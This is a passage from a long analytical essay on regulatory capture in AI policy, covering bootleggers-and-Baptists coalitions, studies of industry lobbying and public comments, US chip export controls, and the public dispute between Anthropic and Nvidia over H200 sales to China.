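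Carpenter and Moss are equally wary of relying on revealing quotations. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence of capture, but it is only one interested party's prediction.

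Sam Altman's 2023 testimony calling for a licensing agency is similarly limited as evidence. Congress did not create the agency, so the testimony cannot show that OpenAI changed the law in its own favour.

Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that requiring proof of intent may cause them to miss real cases, since companies rarely document their efforts to work against the public interest. The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that researchers could look for it in the laws Congress has passed, then check whether an agency has departed from them. That works less well for AI, where critics often accuse companies of shaping the laws themselves.

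### Accepting imperfect bills and unlikely allies

Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, criticises people who agree that AI could cause mass casualties but oppose the bills meant to prevent them, California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Both bills would require developers that spend more than $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and act reasonably to prevent large disasters, but the developers could choose their own precautions.

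Opponents complained that the bills were vaguely worded, that states lacked the staff to enforce them and that small companies would find compliance harder. Salib, a legal scholar who is sceptical of most AI regulation, replies that one could say this about any law. He thinks rejecting a bill makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to expect legislators to offer it.

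Salib does not discuss commercial backers, but his reasoning applies to them. An unfair advantage for a company is one more flaw to weigh when comparing a bill with the realistic alternatives.

He expected that if such bills failed, the likely result would be a worse law or none, which was too pessimistic in at least one case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but then appointed experts whose recommendations became the core of a later California law, SB 53. The forum post *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass…* argues that SB 1047 made SB 53 possible by preparing the legislature and building a coalition. It also claims that each state law makes the next one easier, and notes that Illinois went on to require outside audits, which California had not.

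However, advocates who accept a bad clause to get a good bill passed may not be able to remove it later. The Cato article summarises what the economist Gordon Tullock called a transitional gains trap. Competition soon reduces the extra profit a company gets from a favourable rule, but the company would still lose money if the rule disappeared, so it may fight harder to keep the rule than it fought to get it.

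In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) want an alliance between "doomers", who fear an AI catastrophe, and "ethicists", who campaign against existing harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. They argue that unlikely allies can have unusual influence in Washington. The two groups could jointly support better-staffed regulators, better tests of AI systems, independent audits, public records of accidents and clear legal liability.

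Arnold and Toner want this alliance to stand up to large technology companies, so their article does not endorse a partnership with frontier developers. Their proposals could still create commercial supporters, because mandatory audits would give auditing firms work and a financial reason to defend the requirement. Those firms would be bootleggers in Yandle's sense, although they might have no interest in protecting a frontier developer from competition.

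Some campaigners look further for allies. *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* describes an endorsement from SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The union's letter to the governor suggested it was mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, though a later open letter from the entertainment industry showed more interest in extinction risk. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, points to more than 800 community groups organising against data centres over local concerns such as water and electricity bills, and argues that allies can be useful without sharing safety advocates' beliefs. Their aims may also differ, so a group that wants to stop a local building project could lose interest if the developer moves it elsewhere.

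In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that safety advocates gain much from joining a broad coalition about present-day harms. As junior members, they can occasionally add a helpful provision to a child-safety bill, but other groups set the priorities. His title points to another option, bargaining over the preemption that industry wants.

Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, have drafted such a bargain. Leicht explains in *the flood* that their Great American AI Act would create a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI and make it easier to enforce. In return, industry would get preemption of many state laws on AI development. *A Coalition For The Future* calls this general kind of deal "fundamentally good" because it would unite people who want safeguards with people who want faster progress.

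American carmakers accepted a comparable trade when they supported stricter federal fuel-economy standards under President Obama. According to the Cato article, they wanted one national standard to replace differing state rules, many of which were stricter. They also got easier terms for light trucks, which were especially profitable. Campaigners considering a similar bargain on AI would need to compare the new federal requirements with the state laws they would lose.

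### If coalitions are normal, they may still do harm

The main objection to this argument is that a common practice can still be a bad one. Yandle and Smith think bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions are widespread and harmful. Dickinson does not think all regulation is futile, but he expects it to drift towards what concentrated industries prefer. A rule could therefore be sound when it passes and become worse later.

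Defenders can concede this and still argue that people should judge each rule by its content and results. Moss and Carpenter offer a simple way to frame the problem. Let *B* be a rule's benefits, *K* its ordinary costs and *C* the loss from capture. The rule leaves the public better off if *B* − *K* − *C* is positive, although one could set a higher threshold for accepting it.

Suppose a rule has benefits of $100 million and ordinary costs of $40 million. If capture wastes another $20 million, the public still gains $40 million. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture, and they would try to reduce the waste while keeping the rule. If capture instead wastes $70 million, the public loses $10 million. This is strong capture, which justifies removing or replacing the rule.

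They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mostly from established American agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration, that have had decades to develop defences against industry influence. This evidence is less reassuring about a new agency, or about AI laws whose effects nobody has yet measured.

Legislators have no results to examine when they vote, so at first they have to judge a rule by its text. Sometimes the text is enough. Anyone who read the scrubber rule could have asked why a plant that burned clean coal needed the same equipment as one that burned dirty coal. But the verdict on a rule also depends on what people compare it with. Moss and Carpenter compare a captured rule with no rule, whereas critics such as Dickinson would rather have courts apply existing law. An AI safety law could be better than no rule and still be worse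 than leaving the courts to apply existing law.

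## The case that AI companies mostly weaken safety rules

Andreessen and Sacks accuse AI companies of seeking strict rules, and people who defend mixed coalitions often accept that description. Some researchers dispute it and think AI companies use most of their political influence to make safety rules weak, voluntary or late, or to prevent them altogether. On this view, the companies' most useful allies are people who sincerely value innovation or economic freedom.

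### An alliance for weaker rules

Yandle's scheme also applies when companies want weaker rules. The bootlegger is then a company that would save money if a proposal failed. The Baptist might be an economist who thinks regulation slows growth, or a programmer who believes everyone should be free to share software.

Large developers have a reason to join such an alliance. They compete mostly with one another, so a costly rule would bring them few extra customers. The rule in the earlier example cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue $10 million a year. If it also required a review before each release, and the delays cost the developer 1 per cent of its revenue, the developer would lose another $100 million, ten times the cost of complying. Trade associations help large developers share the cost of lobbying against such a rule.

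The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the public side of this effort as a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation. The institute, which wants to change the direction of AI development, thinks the campaign has helped reverse American federal policy and make Europe more reluctant to regulate. Rivalry between countries is another argument for removing rules, although Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks national security requires stronger ones.

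### What policy experts feared

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The researchers spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers. Four of the interviews were with people from European Union or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

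They define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do, but without requiring proof of intent. Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, and rules that cover businesses using AI models but not the companies developing them. Some also feared skewed regulation, which would pursue some public goals while neglecting others.

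Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered much. One said developers were not yet trying to keep out competitors through regulation because they had not successfully commercialised their products. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. The first point is out of date, since Anthropic alone claimed tens of thousands of start-ups as customers by late 2025. The second still applies to companies trying to reach the frontier, but not to smaller developers who adapt existing models.

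The former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company would then avoid new spending, while its competitors would have to catch up. Such a rule could burden a small company yet be too weak to change the large one's behaviour, so both kinds of capture can occur at once.

Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

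| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting companies' voluntary policies as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Holding private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories and so influencing what they study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside industry as out of date |
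| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Funding sympathetic candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of bodies that set technical standards |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

Another five channels, including the "revolving door" of people moving between government and industry jobs, came up in three to six interviews each. These counts measure how many interviewees considered a channel important, but not how much it changed policy.

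A company can capture academia without changing anyone's mind. The former staffer said companies can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". For example, a company might endow a professorship for someone who already thinks regulation harms innovation. The professor remains sincere, but their side of the debate gains money and attention.

Several interviewees said companies wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of general-purpose models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) suggests a risk in this approach, using a mathematical model in which a developer creates a general-purpose system and specialist companies adapt it. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists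 can improve safety and performance.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Without regulation, the developer provides six units of safety and a specialist adds two, for a total of eight. The government then requires specialists to sell products with at least seven units. The developer cuts its own effort to four, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist adds three, and the total falls from eight to seven. The model cannot show whether real developers would respond this way.

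The interviews are useful because the experts knew about meetings and relationships that rarely appear in public records. However, the sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through people they knew. They also asked only about harmful corporate influence, so the results can't be used to estimate how often companies improved a policy. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. There was little to capture at the time, because the United States, Britain and the EU were not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

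### Capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for signs of capture and compiled a list of 27 patterns, including lobbying, political donations and retaliation against whistleblowers. Seventy-five articles came from Reuters and covered the periods around the EU AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a private forum where researchers shared news.

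They found 249 cases across the 100 articles. The most common were attempts to influence public debate or the production of knowledge. The second most common were what they call "elusion of law", mainly cases in which companies disregarded laws on competition, privacy, copyright or labour, or interpreted them in contentious ways.

Arguments used to justify these practices appeared in 49 articles. The most frequent, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to competitiveness in 12. Appeals to the national interest were also common.

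These are all arguments for fewer or looser rules. Others on the researchers' list are for waiting until the technology matures or relying on companies' own pledges. None of the 11 recurring arguments is for licensing or any other strict rule that might keep out competitors. Governments sometimes repeated the industry's arguments, most often when discussing competitiveness.

The total of 249 calls for caution, partly because the researchers collected the 25 forum articles for being about capture, so all of them predictably contained examples. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The Reuters sample is therefore a better guide to ordinary news coverage, although 64 of its 75 articles still contained at least one case.

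Deciding what counted as capture was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they could not settle. That probably removed some mistakes, but another team might have reached a different total.

The list is also very broad. A company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily captured anyone, and the offence may have nothing to do with AI safety rules. The list has no separate pattern for seeking strict rules to burden competitors, so the researchers may have been less likely to record that behaviour. They acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any of these practices affected policy. Their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency goes well beyond what a count of cases in news articles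 can support.

### Safety techniques as an argument against law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can also use technical safety measures to deflect regulation. They build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how designers of file-sharing networks tried to get around copyright law. In this account, companies can design a product so that an existing law may not apply to it, or use technology to influence future laws.

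Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance mostly concern privacy. In 2018, Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data to learn whether people who saw an online advertisement later bought something in a shop. Google said the encryption prevented either company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information. If encrypted data does not count as personal data, privacy law may not restrict what companies do with it. The encryption could therefore protect customers while letting the companies do more with information about them.

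Their argument about AI safety is about future laws. Several frontier developers have published "if-then commitments", which are promises to add protections if tests show that a model has reached a specified level of capability. These companies describe their tests as rigorous. But OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that methods of testing AI risks were "nascent", and Anthropic made a similar point about California's SB 1047 in 2024, calling the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

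Yew and Judge think these claims reinforce each other. The claim that the tests are rigorous makes voluntary commitments look sufficient, while the claim that the science is immature gives governments a reason to fund more research before they pass binding rules. That research then makes the voluntary commitments look more credible.

Both claims can be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise its policy next month but too unreliable to put in a law that takes years to amend. However, companies could call the science immature for as long as researchers are still improving it. Their argument would be more convincing if they said what evidence would justify a binding rule.

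Anthropic has been accused both of weakening safety rules and, by Sacks, of using fear to promote regulation. These accusations do not necessarily conflict, because a company can want some rules and resist others, or support a general principle while trying to weaken the details.

In another example, Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final law exempts much open-source AI, though not prohibited or high-risk systems. Google got much of what it wanted, but this does not show that its request led to the exemption. Many programmers and researchers value open software for reasons unrelated to Google's profits, so they were potential Baptists for the exemption.

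Officials may also trust a technical method too much. Yew and Judge cite a European Parliament document about Constitutional AI, a training method in which an AI system evaluates outputs against written principles. The document says the method "ensures" that the AI follows those principles. If legislators believe this, they may see less need for human oversight. It may also become harder to decide which person or company is responsible when the system causes harm.

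Yew and Judge's examples show that a useful safety technique can also serve a company's political interests. Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques are necessarily ineffective, and their examples do not show how often companies use safety work this way or whether it changed any legislator's decision.

### What companies submit in writing

If companies influence regulators by controlling technical information, they might be expected to fill their written submissions with it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they do, using public comments sent to American agencies. The comments came from 40 federal dockets, which are files on proposed rules or requests for information. Removing short, duplicate and unreadable comments left 2,664 of the original 13,698.

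They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and tested the method against comments they had marked by hand. They then compared types of commenters, adjusting for comment length and for differences between organisations and between dockets.

Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. For comments of the same length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

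Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Over half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, who included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone do not appear to be a means of capturing regulators through technical information.

This is good evidence that companies don't simply overwhelm agencies with research, but weaker evidence about their overall influence. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. A company can leave the legal argument to its association and write a shorter, less formal comment itself.

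An agency may also listen to a company that cites very little. Tran and colleagues point to earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields. They could not test this for AI because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. They also did not record whether each comment asked for stricter or weaker rules, so we cannot tell from their results which way companies were pushing.

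### Private lobbying and researchers' views

Companies do much of their lobbying in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation of general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private. One congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any such regulation. If this is typical, critics who rely on public endorsements will overestimate how much companies want strict rules.

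The claim is hard to check because official records can show who met whom but often reveal little about what anyone requested. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Companies also accounted for 77 per cent of registered meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials that year. These figures show that companies had far more access than other groups, but lobbyists could use that access to ask for strict rules, weak rules or none.

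Researchers' political views may affect what they count as capture. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) propose an "explicitly anti-capitalist approach" in *AI Policy for Whom?* and argue that AI governance must confront capitalist interests. Someone with that view is likely to see industry influence as harmful, while free-market critics are more likely to notice when a strict rule protects a large company. Neither group's politics make its evidence wrong, but each has reason to look harder for one kind of capture.

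People disagree about what the public interest requires. Interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. If companies defeat a safety bill, someone who thinks existing law is adequate may consider that a good result. To call it capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, a critic would first have to show that the public would have been better off with the bill.

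### Proposed safeguards

Wei and colleagues most emphasize building expertise outside industry. They want more funding for government bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards, and for independent researchers, think tanks and auditors. Universities would also need access to computing power, since they often depend on companies for it to study large models.

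One proposal is to involve civil society groups before legislators draft a bill, because early drafts determine much of what follows. Others include independent reviews of new rules, public advocates within agencies, and strict limits on moving between government and industry. However, wider consultation takes time, and the limits on movement could deprive agencies of people who understand the technology.

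Wei and colleagues also suggest disclosing more lobbying meetings and gifts. Most interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough, although one considered existing American disclosure laws effective. Many thought there was little anyone could do about cultural influence, such as officials' admiration for well-known technology executives.

Birhane and colleagues draw on efforts to limit the influence of tobacco, drug and oil companies. They recommend binding rules for contact between government and industry, and a clearer separation of public and private interests. They also want people who help make rules and researchers who study AI's effects on society to declare conflicts of interest. Where governments are already too close to companies, they favour lawsuits, investigative journalism, independent audits and public campaigns. They admit that similar efforts against other industries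 have often fallen short.

Yew and Judge want regulators to ask both whether a safety technique works and what a company gains commercially from it. Both questions require technical knowledge. Without both answers, a regulator might reject a useful protection because it benefits the company, or accept it as a substitute for a law because it works.

Several of these safeguards would also help against the capture that Andreessen and Sacks fear. Independent experts could identify licensing requirements that add nothing to safety, as well as unjustified exemptions. But public campaigns for tougher rules could make this capture easier by supplying the Baptists for a company that wants to burden its competitors.

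## National-security agencies as a third party to the coalition

In Yandle's Sunday-closing story, the churches and the bootleggers are both outside the government and want a rule from it. A national-security agency may both want a rule for its own purposes, such as military advantage, and write it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes most export controls on commercial technology. It consults the Pentagon and other departments, and the White House can direct it.

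A national-security agency depends less on its coalition partners than companies and safety advocates do. It has staff, money and access to the president, so it doesn't need a company to pay for a campaign. It can often issue a rule under an existing law without a vote in Congress. It may also keep its evidence secret, which makes its claims hard for companies and safety advocates to check. The government may also be a customer of the companies it regulates. The Pentagon, for example, uses commercial AI models and may dislike the limits that developers put on them.

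An AI company's support for a rule is weaker evidence of capture when the rule comes from a security agency, because the agency might have issued the same rule if every developer had stayed silent. Companies can still influence the exceptions to a rule and how long it lasts.

### Are security officials Baptists or bootleggers?

The main reason to call national-security agencies Baptists is their stated purpose. When BIS tightened its chip controls in 2023, it said it wanted to keep China from obtaining technology for advanced weapons and military AI. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) lists human rights abuses as another stated concern. The officials who wrote the controls do not earn more when a Chinese company goes without chips. As Baptists usually do, they also give politicians a public justification and monitor whether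 companies comply.

National-security agencies are arguably bootleggers because a rule can bring the government power and money. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on "remote access", the use of chips in someone else's data centre over the internet. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. With the new rule, BIS appears to claim some power over remote access without that law.

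Money is a weaker motive for national-security agencies. Since January 2026, the United States has charged a 25 per cent duty on certain AI chips that pass through the country on their way to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* notes that the proceeds go to federal revenue. A duty on $2 billion of chips would bring in $500 million, but none of that money would go to the officials who decide whether to allow the sale. The duty also gives the government a financial reason to permit exports that a strict security policy would block.

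There is also a case for using neither label, because "the government" is several bodies that may disagree. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. An agency that simply wanted more power would have no obvious reason to say that others had written the rule granting it.

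The labels "bootlegger" and "Baptist" probably fit particular decisions better than whole agencies. One test is whether officials would still support a control if another department had the authority to enforce it. An official who cares mainly about the military danger should still support it.

### How a rule at home becomes a rule for foreigners

In *Baptists and Bootleggers for the Environment* (1995), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre examined 13 American laws that used or threatened import restrictions to make other countries protect wildlife and natural resources. She found that these laws were more than attempts by industry to escape foreign competition. They usually followed an earlier dispute over a conservation standard that environmentalists had wanted and American producers might have opposed. Once the standard applied to them, the producers wanted their foreign competitors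 to meet it too or lose access to the American market. Environmentalists wanted the standard to cover more of the world, so the former opponents became allies.

This happened with American rules on shrimp fishing. Sea turtles can drown in shrimp nets, so in 1987 the federal government began requiring American shrimpers to fit their nets with a device that lets turtles escape. Many shrimpers objected, and in 1989 some blockaded ports on the Gulf of Mexico. Later that year, Congress barred imports of shrimp from countries without comparable protection for turtles, which gave shrimpers who had fought the device a reason to support its use abroad.

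In a hypothetical example, the device raises an American shrimper's cost from $10.00 to $10.50 a kilogram, so a foreign competitor whose cost is $10.20 can undercut him. If the competitor must also spend 50 cents a kilogram on protecting turtles, its cost rises to $10.70 and the American regains his price advantage, though he still pays for the device.

Legislators find such a law easy to support because much of the cost falls on foreigners, who cannot vote against them. In her 2000 book, *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy*, DeSombre extended the research to endangered species, air pollution and fisheries, and asked which American rules the government tried to spread abroad and how well it succeeded. According to a summary from GIWPS, a research institute at Georgetown University, she found that power and threats played a significant role. A country that sells a lot of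 shrimp to Americans has a strong reason to adopt the American standard, whether or not it wants to protect turtles.

Her work suggests that AI developers who opposed a safety law could start supporting it abroad once they have to obey it at home, and that such support would not prove they had wanted the original law for protection. But a foreign company can face this pressure only if it needs something from the country that imposes the rule, as shrimp exporters needed American customers and Chinese AI companies need American chips.

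### Who supported the chip controls

Export controls on AI chips only partly resemble DeSombre's cases. American AI developers were not trying to extend to China a limit on chips that they already faced at home. The controls also do not require Chinese developers to meet any safety standard. They make computing power harder and more expensive for those developers to obtain, which is closer to directly raising rivals' costs.

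| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on selling advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter controls, with a new limit on "performance density" to stop buyers from combining many small chips |
| January 2025 | The Diffusion Rule requires licences for advanced chips worldwide and limits how many some countries can buy |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department decides not to enforce the Diffusion Rule |
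| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal |
| November 2026 | New controls cover remote access, and the Commerce Department formally withdraws the Diffusion Rule |

Anthropic was the most outspoken developer in favour of strict controls. In March 2025, it asked the Trump administration to restrict the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that the controls did not then cover. It also wanted foreign governments to sign agreements against smuggling before their countries could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). The following month, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) supported the Diffusion Rule and called an American lead in computing power "essential for national security and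 economic prosperity".

Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in restricting chip sales to China. Chinese developers with fewer chips would be weaker competitors, and chips that Nvidia could not sell in China might become available to American customers. People from the security agencies have also joined the company. Chhabra (2025), who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council before moving to Anthropic, argued in Senate testimony that Chinese companies were making up for their shortage of computing power through "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. He may have held the same view of China in government, so his move does not show that Anthropic bought his opinion.

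Other technology companies disagreed. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts Anthropic's position with those of Microsoft and Nvidia. Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres in many countries, called the Diffusion Rule "simply incomprehensible and unworkable" in *America Last* (2025), but insisted that American industry did not oppose stronger export controls on AI chips. Oracle could lose foreign business under the rule, so its objection was as self-interested as Anthropic's support.

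The rule also attracted supporters who wanted data centres and jobs to stay in the United States. In a letter about its replacement, Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration to keep incentives for companies to train their most capable models at home. They said American workers should build the country's lead in AI, and they wanted strong security requirements for overseas data centres. One clause could therefore satisfy both people who feared China and those worried about employers moving abroad.

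About two weeks after Anthropic defended the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the existing controls on China stayed in place. Anthropic's preferences and government policy therefore overlapped on China but not on worldwide licensing, which is evidence that the company did not control the policy.

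### What Anthropic and Nvidia said about each other

Nvidia's loss of business was the most obvious. It once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13 per cent of its revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026.

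Anthropic and Nvidia first clashed publicly over smuggling. Anthropic described people hiding processors beneath a false pregnant belly and packing electronics with live lobsters. Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales" and said American companies should concentrate on innovation. Both stories had a factual basis, but the woman with the false belly was carrying ordinary Intel processors, and the lobster shipment contained 70 high-end display cards. The incidents showed that people smuggle computer parts into China, but not that anyone was smuggling enough AI chips to affect Chinese developers.

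Huang went on to question Amodei's motives, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says allowing Nvidia H200 sales…*. He said Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. He later said that chief executives who ask governments for more AI regulation have "deeply conflicted" intentions and are "advocating for themselves", which appeared to refer to Amodei. Huang was also advocating for his own company's sales, so the same suspicion applied to him.

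In January 2026, after the administration agreed to allow H200 sales, Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then "bragging, oh yeah, Boeing made the case". The comparison implied that officials had put an American company's sales ahead of safety, although he said he did not mean anyone in particular. Nvidia replied that critics of the policy were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'* (2026) reports. Nvidia accused the critics of a mistake rather than greed, so its statement was milder than Huang's own comments.

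Nvidia makes processors that run Anthropic's models, and two months earlier it had announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* found Amodei's attack striking because the two companies were business partners. He risked annoying an important supplier, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. It is not strong evidence, because Anthropic could also gain if its Chinese competitors went without the chips.

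### H200 sales by late 2026

The American decision to allow H200 sales came after months of lobbying by Huang, who argued that excluding American chip makers would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions:

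- Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers and follow other compliance procedures.
- An independent American laboratory had to test the chips.

The first two conditions served security and also protected American AI developers from chip shortages. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each. Nvidia had not delivered any of them, and Khaleej Times reported that Chinese companies had held back after guidance from their government.

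Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. But on 17 November, although American policy allowed licensed sales, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the chips and did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Huang had left the company the week before. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports.

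China's reluctance to import American chips weakens Nvidia's argument that selling them helps American security by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. The Chinese government can prevent that dependence by limiting imports. However, it limited them partly to support its own chip makers, the competitors Nvidia had warned about.

Chinese chip makers such as Huawei gain from American export controls because the controls remove their strongest competitor, but nobody supposes that Huawei persuaded the United States to adopt them. This illustrates Carpenter and Moss's point that benefiting from a rule does not prove regulatory capture.

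According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new remote-access rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. A Chinese company's foreign computing contract could therefore need American approval even if it provided far less computing than a frontier developer would use.

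### When the security argument weakens safety rules

The producers DeSombre describes tried to remove their disadvantage by making foreign competitors obey the same rule. A company could also cite foreign competition as a reason to get rid of the rule at home. OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House contained versions of both arguments and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

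In its submission, OpenAI paid particular attention to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had recently released a powerful model for anyone to download. OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared the danger of relying on it to that of relying on Huawei's equipment. It suggested that countries with the easiest access to American chips should keep out Chinese technology that posed security risks. It also asked the federal government to protect American developers from differing state laws in exchange for their voluntary cooperation on security.

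OpenAI would gain if governments discouraged the use of free Chinese models, which compete directly with the models it sells. The danger OpenAI points to may still be real, because the Chinese government might be able to force a company to alter its models. This concern is a reason to test Chinese models and restrict them in sensitive places, but not a reason to place fewer safety requirements on American developers.

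The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that companies and governments both promote it, because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians like simple stories. In Yandle's terms, security officials who sincerely fear China would be the Baptists for deregulation, and AI companies would be the bootleggers.

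1. **A lead will last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months.
2. **Regulation slows innovation.** He argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.
3. **Moving faster makes a country safer.** He argues that weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons later, and eventually encourage governments to deploy systems they cannot control.

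If every country removes its safeguards because it fears the others, all of them become less safe. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

Chhabra's testimony gives some support to Abiri's first reply. If Chinese companies can imitate American models by distillation, some of the benefit of faster American development will pass to them. But a gap on published tests is an imperfect measure of military advantage, and people who expect AI to accelerate its own development may value a lead of only a few months. Abiri's second reply relies heavily on examples from environmental regulation. An emissions standard gave carmakers a reason to develop electric cars, but a requirement to delay a model's release may not encourage any comparable innovation. The evidence he cites from other industries suggests that regulation usually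 has small effects on competitiveness. That would weaken the case for deregulation, but it would not prove that rules help.

Companies draw different policy conclusions from the argument about China. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for both strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Slowing Chinese developers is compatible with regulating American ones, since controlling the supply of chips may give American companies more time to be careful. The combination would be harder to defend if the controls failed, because regulated American developers would then face stronger competition.

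### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

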